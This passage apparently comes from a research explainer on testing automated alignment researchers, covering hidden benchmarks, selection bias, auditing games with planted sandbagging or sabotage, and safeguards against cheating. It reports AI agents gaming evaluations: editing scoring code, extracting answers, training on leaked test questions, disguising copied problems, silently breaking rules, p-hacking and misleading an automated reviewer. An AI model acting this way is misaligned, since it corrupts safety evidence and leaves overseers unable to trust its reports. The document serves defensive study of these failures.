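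A test on shifted data can catch a shortcut only if the shortcut depends on something the shift changed. To catch these two, the test would have needed candidate answers produced in a different way, for example one answer per problem from a source the AAR had never seen. Wen and colleagues recommend trying AAR methods on entirely new datasets. They also kept mathematics and code out of the AARs' main search, because the AARs found so many ways to solve those tasks without using the teacher.

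### Ten failures and one hidden benchmark each

The second study, from August 2026, tested generalisation much more thoroughly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AARs work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. (The revised version has the more cautious title given earlier.) For each failure, the AARs optimised three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

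share closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. An AAR therefore can't get a high overall score by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

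For each failure, one further benchmark stayed hidden from the AARs, and it had to test the same mechanism as the others with different material. The table shows the share of the gap that the winning method closed on the optimised benchmarks, what was new in the hidden benchmark, and the size of the larger model on which the researchers repeated the training.

| Failure | Gap closed | New in the hidden benchmark | Larger model |
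|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) | 67% | Another family of attacks and another scorer | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations | 2 times |
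| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the other benchmarks | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Games left out of the other benchmarks | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on the larger models. This is good evidence that the AARs did more than fit the benchmarks they were given.

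The AARs also beat 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed methods for seven of the failures. The AARs took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each AAR result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The rule that a hidden benchmark must test the same mechanism limits what a pass can show. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because it was told to. They hid a benchmark on lying under pressure, so the result is evidence that the trained model lies less under pressure, but little evidence that it lies less when told to. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden material came from a benchmark that the AARs were already optimising, so it is closer to a shifted distribution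 than to a new benchmark.

The tests for side effects were weaker still. To be accepted, a method had to avoid a statistically significant drop in general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that rule reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten methods still passed. If the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because some share an untrained model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the revision says "largely preserving".

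### What happens with only one benchmark to optimise

An appendix describes what the AARs produced when Chen and colleagues gave them a single benchmark. One team optimised only for Open Prompt Injection. The researchers then tried its winning method on two tests from Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection, and on InjecAgent, which tests agents that use tools.

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
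|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The method failed both Tensor Trust tests, and on one it made the model worse. It did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was built for. InjecAgent was the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, so a team that relied on it alone would have accepted a method that fails elsewhere. A hidden set should contain several benchmarks that differ from one another and from the optimised ones.

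The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight AARs and a different benchmark for each team. The median AAR closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On the benchmarks a team had not optimised for, its winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. A separate check rejected many methods that scored well by refusing harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the accepted ones.

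None of these AARs could see the test questions, so they had not memorised the answers. Their methods fitted the general form of a benchmark, such as its style of attack or scoring method, so testing them on any number of new examples of the same form would have shown the same large gains. A developer can also overfit to the particular questions in a test, and adding more questions does help to detect that.

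### How a test set becomes a validation set

Every benchmark score includes some luck, so a developer who tests many methods and keeps the one with the best score tends to pick one that got lucky. This happens even if the developer is honest and never sees the questions.

Suppose an AAR produces 150 methods that are all equally good, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. The standard error is the typical size of that noise. The expected score of the best method, in standard errors above the true value, is

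150 × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^149 dx ≈ 2.6,

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. For 10 methods the figure is 1.5 and for 1,000 it is 3.2, so most of the harm comes early in the search.

On a benchmark with 200 questions, the size Chen and colleagues report as their average, a method with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points.

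The top score among the 150 would therefore average about 78%, even though each has a true accuracy of 70%. The top scorer's expected score in a single test on new questions would be 70%.

Real searches differ from this example in ways that mostly reduce the error. Methods tested on the same questions share some of their random error, and an average over several benchmarks is less noisy than one score. Some methods are also better than others, and if their true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead is real. But the AAR can't tell how much of the lead will remain on new data if it has only the scores it used to pick the winner.

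The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a developer uses a hidden benchmark to choose among finalists. For their last tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark. They say this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice. They chose among three finalists for at least seven of the failures. If three finalists are equally good, the best score is expected to overstate the chosen method's performance by about 0.85 standard errors, or 2.7 points in the example above. That error is modest, but the final evidence still has to come from a test that played no part in the choice.

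### How much reuse matters in practice

Overfitting from reuse is often milder than this arithmetic suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents improve models on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on data the agents never used. Bertran, Roth and Wu also cite earlier work with similar results, including a study of over a hundred machine learning competitions that found little overfitting to public leaderboards.

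Their explanation is that good methods can usually be described briefly. A fresh agent that received only the training data and a 32-token summary of a method matched the original in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can contain little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

Bertran and colleagues also limited the feedback to one bit, telling the agent only whether a model had beaten its previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores, and the restriction gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score is within

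ε = √(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

of the true score, where *n* is the number of validation examples and *N* is the number of different feedback records that could have led to that point. For 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence in all seven together. Put 200 examples into the same formula and the margins become about 12 and 23 points. A worst-case guarantee is nearly useless for a safety benchmark of that size, even if the actual error is small.

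Agents with fewer restrictions did overfit. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the true one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Trying to reproduce the result from a short summary exposed all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. An AAR could run that check with little effort by starting a fresh copy of itself, but the check would not have caught the prompt-injection method, because a copy following the same steps would presumably have got the same narrow gain.

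Reusing a validation set can also lead agents to submit the wrong model. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents entered machine learning competitions and would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points if their final entries had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. It attributes the gap partly to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice, and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores.

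### Petri as the final test

For the final test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. The auditor receives a description of the failure, invents a new scenario and tries to draw out the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns. A judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Petri shares no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, and the researchers didn't use it to select anything in the main experiments. The winning methods made the models safer for almost every failure and number of turns.

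The researchers also tested whether a higher benchmark score predicts a better audit. For two failures, they ranked the accepted methods by benchmark score and audited four from different places in the ranking, with 100 conversations each.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
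| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, a method with middling benchmark scores was about as safe as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains beyond that point may not make a model safer, that such small models may not be able to get much safer, or that safety keeps improving but too slowly to show in a comparison of four methods. Luck may also have exaggerated the winner's lead on the benchmarks. A method near the bottom slightly improved the model's scores on the deception benchmarks but made it measurably worse in the audit.

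A higher benchmark score sometimes went with a worse audit result. In an extra run on sycophancy, the AARs could use only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The best of these closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts. But it did worse than the ordinary search in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

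Petri can't serve as a final test if the AARs optimise it. In another experiment, 12 AARs spent a week improving the Petri scores of a 32-billion-parameter model across ten kinds of harm. The highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap on the study's combined measure, but a refusal check rejected it because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers had predicted this way of raising the score and set up the check beforehand. The best accepted submission closed 22%. In a parallel run with a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed the refusal check by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale, so it may have passed by luck.

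The same caution applies to the study's most practical result. Claude Sonnet 5, working as an AAR, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This took about 60 hours and roughly 2,400 training examples. But the AAR used that audit score to choose the best of over 50 attempts, so confirming the result would take a different kind of audit.

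Petri is not a fully independent test, even when nobody optimises for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and it may share blind spots with the Claude model behind the AARs. Each audit also started from a description of one known failure.

### Who should choose and hide the tests

An automated researcher can run a suite of held-out tests alone. People can choose the benchmarks, models and pass mark in advance, and a program can do the scoring, though any judge model it uses can make mistakes. Repeating the training on a larger model takes more computing power but no new ideas. The automated researcher can also report how many methods it tried and reproduce its result from a short summary.

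Someone other than the AAR has to choose the tests and keep them hidden from it. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents with full access to scientific projects distorted the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, in some cases by using test data to choose a model. Blocking access to the hidden data, as Chen and colleagues did, is not always enough, because many of their hidden benchmarks are public. An AAR that has read the literature could guess which ones a tester is likely to use, and it may even have seen the questions during training. An unpublished benchmark written after the AAR's training ended avoids both problems.

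The choice of tests limits which weaknesses they can reveal. Tests on mathematics and code revealed differences between the two weak-to-strong methods because the researchers had thought to run them. The same is true of the Tensor Trust tests, which showed that the prompt-injection method was narrow. An AAR could propose further tests, but it would probably concentrate on weaknesses it had already considered, as when it attacks its own defence.

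Some failures have no benchmark. Anthropic notes that a failure may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built one, and that accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. The study also didn't check whether the gains would last if the model were then trained at length on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can't measure alignment directly and have to rely on proxies. If a method passes every hidden test, that is evidence that it works on the failures those tests cover, but an AAR can't get evidence about other failures by running the same suite again.

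## Using planted flaws to measure what a passed test is worth

Passing a test is weak evidence for a claim until researchers know the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a flaw when one is present. A single positive control shows only that the test can detect a flaw. To measure power, researchers run the test on many models or defences with deliberately planted flaws and count how often it detects them.

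### What a pass does to the probability

Suppose 100 papers each report a working defence and only 20 of them are right. The 20% is invented, but a low figure is reasonable because Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly refuted most published defences. Suppose a test catches 75% of false claims and never rejects a true one. It rejects 60 of the 80 false claims and passes the other 20, along with all 20 true ones. A claim that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being true.

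More generally, if a share *p* of claims are true, and the test has power *w* and wrongly rejects a share *a* of true claims, then

P(true, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)].

A second test of equal power, whose misses are independent of the first test's, catches 15 of the 20 remaining false claims. That leaves 20 true claims and 5 false ones, so a claim that passes both tests has an 80% probability of being true. If the second test misses exactly the same flaws as the first, it catches none of the remaining false claims and the probability stays at 50%. If it catches a quarter of the flaws that the first one missed, the probability is 20/35, or 57%. A team can measure how much the two tests' misses overlap by running both on the same planted flaws.

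When most claims are false, tests need high power to justify high confidence in a claim that passes. A single test would need nearly 99% power to raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 95%. Passing three independent tests with 75% power each would raise it to 94%.

### How to measure power

The procedure needs a planter and a tester:

1. The planter builds some cases with a known flaw and some without, and confirms that each flaw is really there.
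2. The planter gives some of the sound cases harmless oddities, so that the tester can't succeed just by noticing that someone has altered a model.
3. The tester, who doesn't know which cases have flaws, runs the test as they would on a real result.
4. The tester records a verdict on every case, and describes any flaw they think they have found, before the planter reveals the answers.
5. They report the share of flawed cases that the tester caught, which estimates the power, and the share of sound cases that the tester wrongly flagged, which is the false alarm rate.

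Estimates of a test's power and false alarm rate are rough when they rest on few cases. If a test catches 15 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its power runs from about 53% to 89%. With no false alarms, a pass would then raise the probability that the result is sound from the starting 20% to somewhere between 35% and 69%. Even zero false alarms on 20 sound cases is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 14%.

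*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to plant a flaw in an image-classifier defence. For each picture, researchers replace the defended classifier's last layer with one trained to give one label to copies of the picture with small changes and another to copies with the largest changes an attacker is allowed to make. A permitted change that flips the label therefore always exists, and a competent attack should find it. This tells researchers more than attacking an undefended model does, because the other layers, which may be obstructing the attack, are still in place.

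They tried this on 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all overstated their robustness. To pass, the original attack had to find the planted flaw for at least 95% of pictures. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed. One attack, used on a defence that nobody had yet broken, found the flaw for only 4% of pictures. The low score led the researchers to a coding error. When they fixed it and ran the attack for longer, the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

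In one of the two evaluations that wrongly passed, the attack worked but its users had aimed it at the wrong label, a mistake that makes no difference on a planted case. In the other, the planted flaw was so easy that random changes to the picture found it more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the planted flaw and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random changes do nearly as well at that point, the attack's success shows very little.

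### Hidden behaviour in language models

Researchers plant a flaw in a language model by training the model to have it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. In an auditing game, an auditor investigates such a model without knowing what the flaw is.

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the goal of pleasing the automated scorers used in training, and they had trained it to conceal this goal. Four human teams looked for it. A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same problem to an AI agent, which can start over any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts.

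In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on many more flaws. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways, which gave 56 models. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

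Neither of those agent studies measured false alarms on sound models, but two other experiments mixed sound models with flawed ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere split into two teams. One team trained two models to sandbag, or hide their true ability during a test, and proved that the ability was still there by building in a password that restored it. It also prepared three sound models, two of which had distracting habits such as switching languages mid-answer. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

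In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and included two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results.

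| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams (Marks and colleagues) | Weights and training data for three teams, black-box access only for the fourth | The three teams with fuller access found the hidden goal, and the fourth did not |
| AI agent on the same model (Anthropic) | Chat, training data and internal activity | Found the goal in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
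| AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat only | Identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs |
| The same agent with its best extra tool | Chat and large batches of varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% of runs |
| Human team, first phase (Taylor and colleagues) | Chat, transcripts and internal activity, for 160 person-hours | Caught 1 of 2 sandbaggers and flagged all 3 sound models |
| The same team, second phase | The same, plus training the models, for 80 more person-hours | Caught 1 of 2 and flagged 2 of 3 |
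| AI agent alone (Treutlein and colleagues) | Chat, including the models' private reasoning | Its summary exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Human researcher using that agent's results | The same | Caught all 3 and flagged neither benign model |

People did better than agents in the two games that allow a comparison. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the agent had collected clear evidence against all three saboteurs, but it lost the evidence against two of them when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Anthropic's figures of 13% and 42% may also be too high, because the developers had used the same game while building their agent.

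A test's average power can hide large differences in how often it detects each flaw. With chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. More access to the model didn't necessarily help, since tools for reading its internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that used only its outputs.

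Taylor and colleagues' result shows why an auditing game needs sound models. After the first phase, the testing team was over 90% confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger. In the second phase, the team trained that model on a single correct example, saw its performance jump, and changed its verdict. But it also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which it had caught the first time. Taylor and colleagues say that so few models can't give a detection rate. Catching one flaw out of two is indeed statistically compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

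### Flaws planted in the research itself

An AAR's safety result can be false because the research behind it is flawed, even if nobody has tampered with the model. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. The sabotaged versions contained 33 separate flaws.

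Twenty-five human auditors spent 90 minutes on each project, knowing that half were likely to be sabotaged. They had the full record of the work, two AI-written audits and unlimited computing power to rerun experiments. Across random pairs of their audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project drew more suspicion only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI auditors reached 73% to 74%, although they could not run experiments. On average, human auditors fully identified 17% of the planted flaws and Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32%. The AI auditors' lead could be due to chance.

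A clean audit can be weak evidence that a project is sound. At one threshold of suspicion, the human auditors flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. If 20% of projects were sound, a clean audit would raise the probability that a given project is sound from 20% to only 26%. At a lower threshold, the auditors' power rises to 82%, above the 75% in the first example. But they then also flag 73% of audits of honest projects, so a clean audit would raise the probability to only 27%. A power figure can therefore be very misleading without a false alarm rate.

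When flaws are rare, by contrast, most reports of a flaw can be false. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the audits that reported sabotage would be right.

In the same study, a second audit helped, but less than it would have if audits missed flaws independently. With partial answers counted as half, a single human audit scored 22% on average and the best answers from two audits scored 34%. Independent audits of equally difficult flaws would have scored about 39%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% with one report and 46% with two, compared with about 60% if the reports had been independent. Its second report found only about 13% of what the first had missed. Some flaws were harder for every auditor, and repeating the audit does little to find those. A different auditor may help more, since GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human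 had found even in part.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports much better detection. An AI auditor found errors that the researchers had inserted into an AI research system's records, with an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 combines power with the share of alarms that are correct, and a score that high implies a power of at least 93%. People who could question the audit agent also did far better than people who had only the paper and code. The two studies' results probably differ because their flaws did. An error inserted into a finished claim may conflict with the rest of the record, while Shenoy and colleagues' saboteur could shape the whole project around the false conclusion. Neither figure should be quoted as the power of AI auditing in general.

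### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these measurements is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different from them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that many are easier to find. The researchers studied 33 models, some their own and some from other groups, each trained on a single narrow subject. The training had shifted the models' internal activity even on unrelated text, and the shift revealed the subject. An agent that could see this shift was more than twice as good at naming the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift.

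*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Auditing tools' success at finding the quirks still varied widely between training methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were usually harder still to find in models trained to imitate a model that already had the quirk.

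Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. According to *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), one set of models had learned to answer only yes or no. When an auditor asked for reasons, the models gave none, which helped conceal the planted rule. In another set of 19 models, one auditing tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Taylor and colleagues say that a deliberately trained sandbagger may be harder to catch than one that arises by accident. A low score on planted flaws therefore doesn't prove that a test would miss natural ones.

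One of several replies to the objection is to check whether planting the flaw damaged the model. Wang and colleagues measure whether the model retains its knowledge, converses normally, and reasons and processes text much as it did before. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues also suggest blending the altered weights with the original ones, which weakens the flaw somewhat but leaves a more natural model.

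Another reply is to plant the same flaw in several ways and report the test's power for each. Averaged over all its tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51% of the time on models whose flaws were planted in the way easiest to detect, and 22% on those planted in the hardest. Even with no false alarms, passing a test with 22% power raises the probability that the flaw is absent only from 20% to 24%. Since nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a natural one will resemble, the lowest figure is the safest to rely on.

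It also helps to have a separate team plant the flaws and try to fool the testers. In a trial game run by Taylor and colleagues, the planting team made only a token effort, and the testers mostly succeeded by reading transcripts and prompting the models. When the planters tried hard, the testers relied mainly on the same methods and judged one model in five correctly.

The most direct reply is to use natural flaws that someone found later. Zimmermann and colleagues' result is convincing partly because all 13 evaluations contained real mistakes by researchers. Queen and colleagues' audit agents exposed a real case in which their research system had used test data while developing a model. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and found three. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.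 A team can add such a case to its collection of known flaws and see whether an improved search catches it. But the collection will contain only flaws that somebody eventually found. There may be other incidents that nobody has found yet, so three out of four is probably too high an estimate of that search's power.

### Why the planter and the tester should be different parties

An AAR can do most of the work. It can run a test on hundreds of planted cases, starting each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, and calculate the test's power and false alarm rate. It can also build models with planted flaws from published recipes, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with largely automated methods, and run Wang and colleagues' checks on them. When the task is to describe a flaw rather than give a yes or no verdict, a judge model can compare the description with the correct answer, though people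 should check a sample.

The AAR should not plant the flaws used to measure its own test. It would know the answers, and handing the test to a fresh copy of itself solves only part of the problem. Suppose its relearning test retrains models only on text about the forgotten subject. If the AAR also plants the flaws, it will probably hide knowledge in ways that such retraining uncovers, and it may record a power of 100%. An AAR that hadn't thought of matching the wording of the forgotten questions, which worked for Yoon and colleagues, would leave that method out of both the test and the planted cases.

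The AAR would also benefit from choosing easy flaws, since a high power figure makes its own pass look more impressive. A party with no stake in the result should therefore choose the flaws, decide how many sound cases to include and withhold the answers until the verdicts are in. A different AI system could do some of this, but it may overlook the same kinds of flaw as the AAR. Whoever does it should replace the cases once the AAR has seen the answers. The published result should state who planted the flaws, how they did it, and how many flawed and sound cases there were, so that readers can judge how far to trust the power figure.

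## Keeping an automated researcher from passing its own tests unfairly

Anyone who wants a safety result to hold up is a poor judge of the test that could refute it. Testing involves many small decisions, such as which attack to run, when to stop and whether to blame a failed run on a bug. Authors can have a good reason for each decision and still bias the test, because they can see which choices favour their result.

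Scientists call this p-hacking when it produces a favourable p-value. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if no real effect exists. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant, so when there is no real effect, a sound test gives a significant result 5% of the time.

AI agents p-hack too. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. An analyst who ran *n* independent tests and reported the best would find at least one significant result with probability

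1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 54% for about 15 tests and 98% for about 76. The agents need not have meant to mislead anyone, since trying several analyses and keeping the most striking one is enough. Some corrected for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem, because the data had also influenced which analyses they counted. A more neutral request would probably have produced fewer false findings, but an AAR told to raise a score is under similar pressure.

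Refutation tests are even easier to bias than tests meant to find an effect. An author testing their own defence wants to find no failures, and a weak attack or a short search is enough to produce that result.

### What the agents did

The agents in the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues kept lucky random seeds and extracted answers from the scoring service, and they also solved tasks without using the method under study. On the code task, for example, a strong model was supposed to learn from a weak teacher which programs were correct. Agents instead wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it does not test whether the model can learn from a weak teacher. When the researchers patched the set-up, the agents found further tricks that nobody had expected.

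Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating in the August 2026 study. Of these, 26 were unchanged methods that an AAR had resubmitted to try for a better score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods. Some methods fell into more than one group.

The Claudini experiments, in which agents wrote attack algorithms, had a similar problem. Late in one run, from about version 95, the agent ran out of real improvements. According to Panfilov and colleagues, it then exceeded the length limit on its attacks, searched for lucky random seeds and started each search from the best attack so far. Its training score improved greatly, but its attacks did no better on held-out targets.

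Held-out data would expose some of these tricks but not others:

| Behaviour | Study | Would new data of the same kind expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the luckiest seed | Wen and colleagues | Yes, because luck does not carry over |
| Extracting answers from the scoring service | Wen and colleagues | Yes, because the answers fit only the old questions |
| Running programs to see which work | Wen and colleagues | No, because the agent can run new programs too |
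| Resubmitting an unchanged method | Chen and colleagues | Yes, because luck does not carry over |
| Imitating a benchmark's format | Chen and colleagues | No, because new questions have the same format |
| Starting from the best earlier attack | Panfilov and colleagues | Yes, and it did |
| Starting from the output that the attack had to produce | Panfilov and colleagues | No, because the trick works for any output |

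The last row describes a shortcut that GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts. It lowered the loss on held-out outputs to 0.04, while the best method without the shortcut reached 0.24, so the held-out score alone would have ranked it first. But on a different task, attacking the defended model Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the best of the older algorithms. The researchers had already excluded it from the main comparison because they could see that it was not a better way of searching.

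### Telling agents not to cheat

Telling an automated researcher not to pass its tests unfairly is the easiest safeguard, but it doesn't work well. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their past values instead of learning to predict new ones. AI judges found that agents had exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

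A rule against such shortcuts reduced the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average. The rate fell by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not lower the rate, which was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it. Yet six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned their method in most of the runs where they cheated. These models are no longer the newest, and the researchers designed the tasks to tempt them, so the 57.1% is not an estimate of how often AARs cheat in ordinary research.

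An agent can also lose track of a rule during a long run. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to train a language model and barred them from using OpenAI's models to generate training data. One agent acknowledged the restriction about two and a half hours in. At about seven hours, after several failed training runs, it broke the rule without mentioning it again. The researchers think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

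### What technical safeguards catch and miss

Chen and colleagues froze each method's description before training, which stops an automated researcher from inventing a new rationale after seeing the score. But an automated researcher could still freeze 150 honest descriptions and report only the method that scored best by chance. The frozen text for a refutation test should therefore also state the number of attempts, the rule for stopping and the result that would count as a failure.

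Gunsilius and colleagues propose a further check that would be impractical with human researchers. They reset the agent, run it again on many random subsets of the data, and see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when the result looks good. They measure this with

λ = P(chosen, given a p-value of *x* or less) / P(chosen),

where *x* is the p-value the agent reported. If the p-value was valid before selection, Bayes' rule gives

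P(p-value of *x* or less, given chosen) = λ*x*.

With λ = 2, the correction raises a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06, which is no longer significant. In one application, the agent GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It requires many repeat runs and an agent whose choices are reasonably stable, and it can't make a weak attack strong.

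A separate evaluator keeps the scoring code where an AAR can't edit it. In early trials by Rank and colleagues, one agent changed that code to inflate its results. The evaluator's scores can still leak information, as Wen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues' AARs submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they couldn't change one answer at a time to find out which were correct.

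An automated researcher could raise its leaderboard score by resubmitting the same model. The second score has an even chance of beating the first, and a lower score does no harm if the leaderboard keeps only the best one. One automated researcher called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An evaluator could remove most of the incentive to resubmit by rescoring the leading methods on new questions and ranking them by those scores alone.

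Chen and colleagues used the operating system to isolate the hidden benchmark, keeping it in a separate user account that only the evaluator could read. This helps little if the benchmark is also public. Rank and colleagues gave their agents internet access, and some agents downloaded the evaluation questions and trained on them, although agents generally showed that they knew this was against the rules. An AI judge flagged contaminated data or banned models 23 times in runs by five agents. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 disguised copied programming problems by adding a suffix to the function names.

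Agents must also be isolated from each other for their results to count as separate evidence. During the Claudini experiments, one agent noticed another using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

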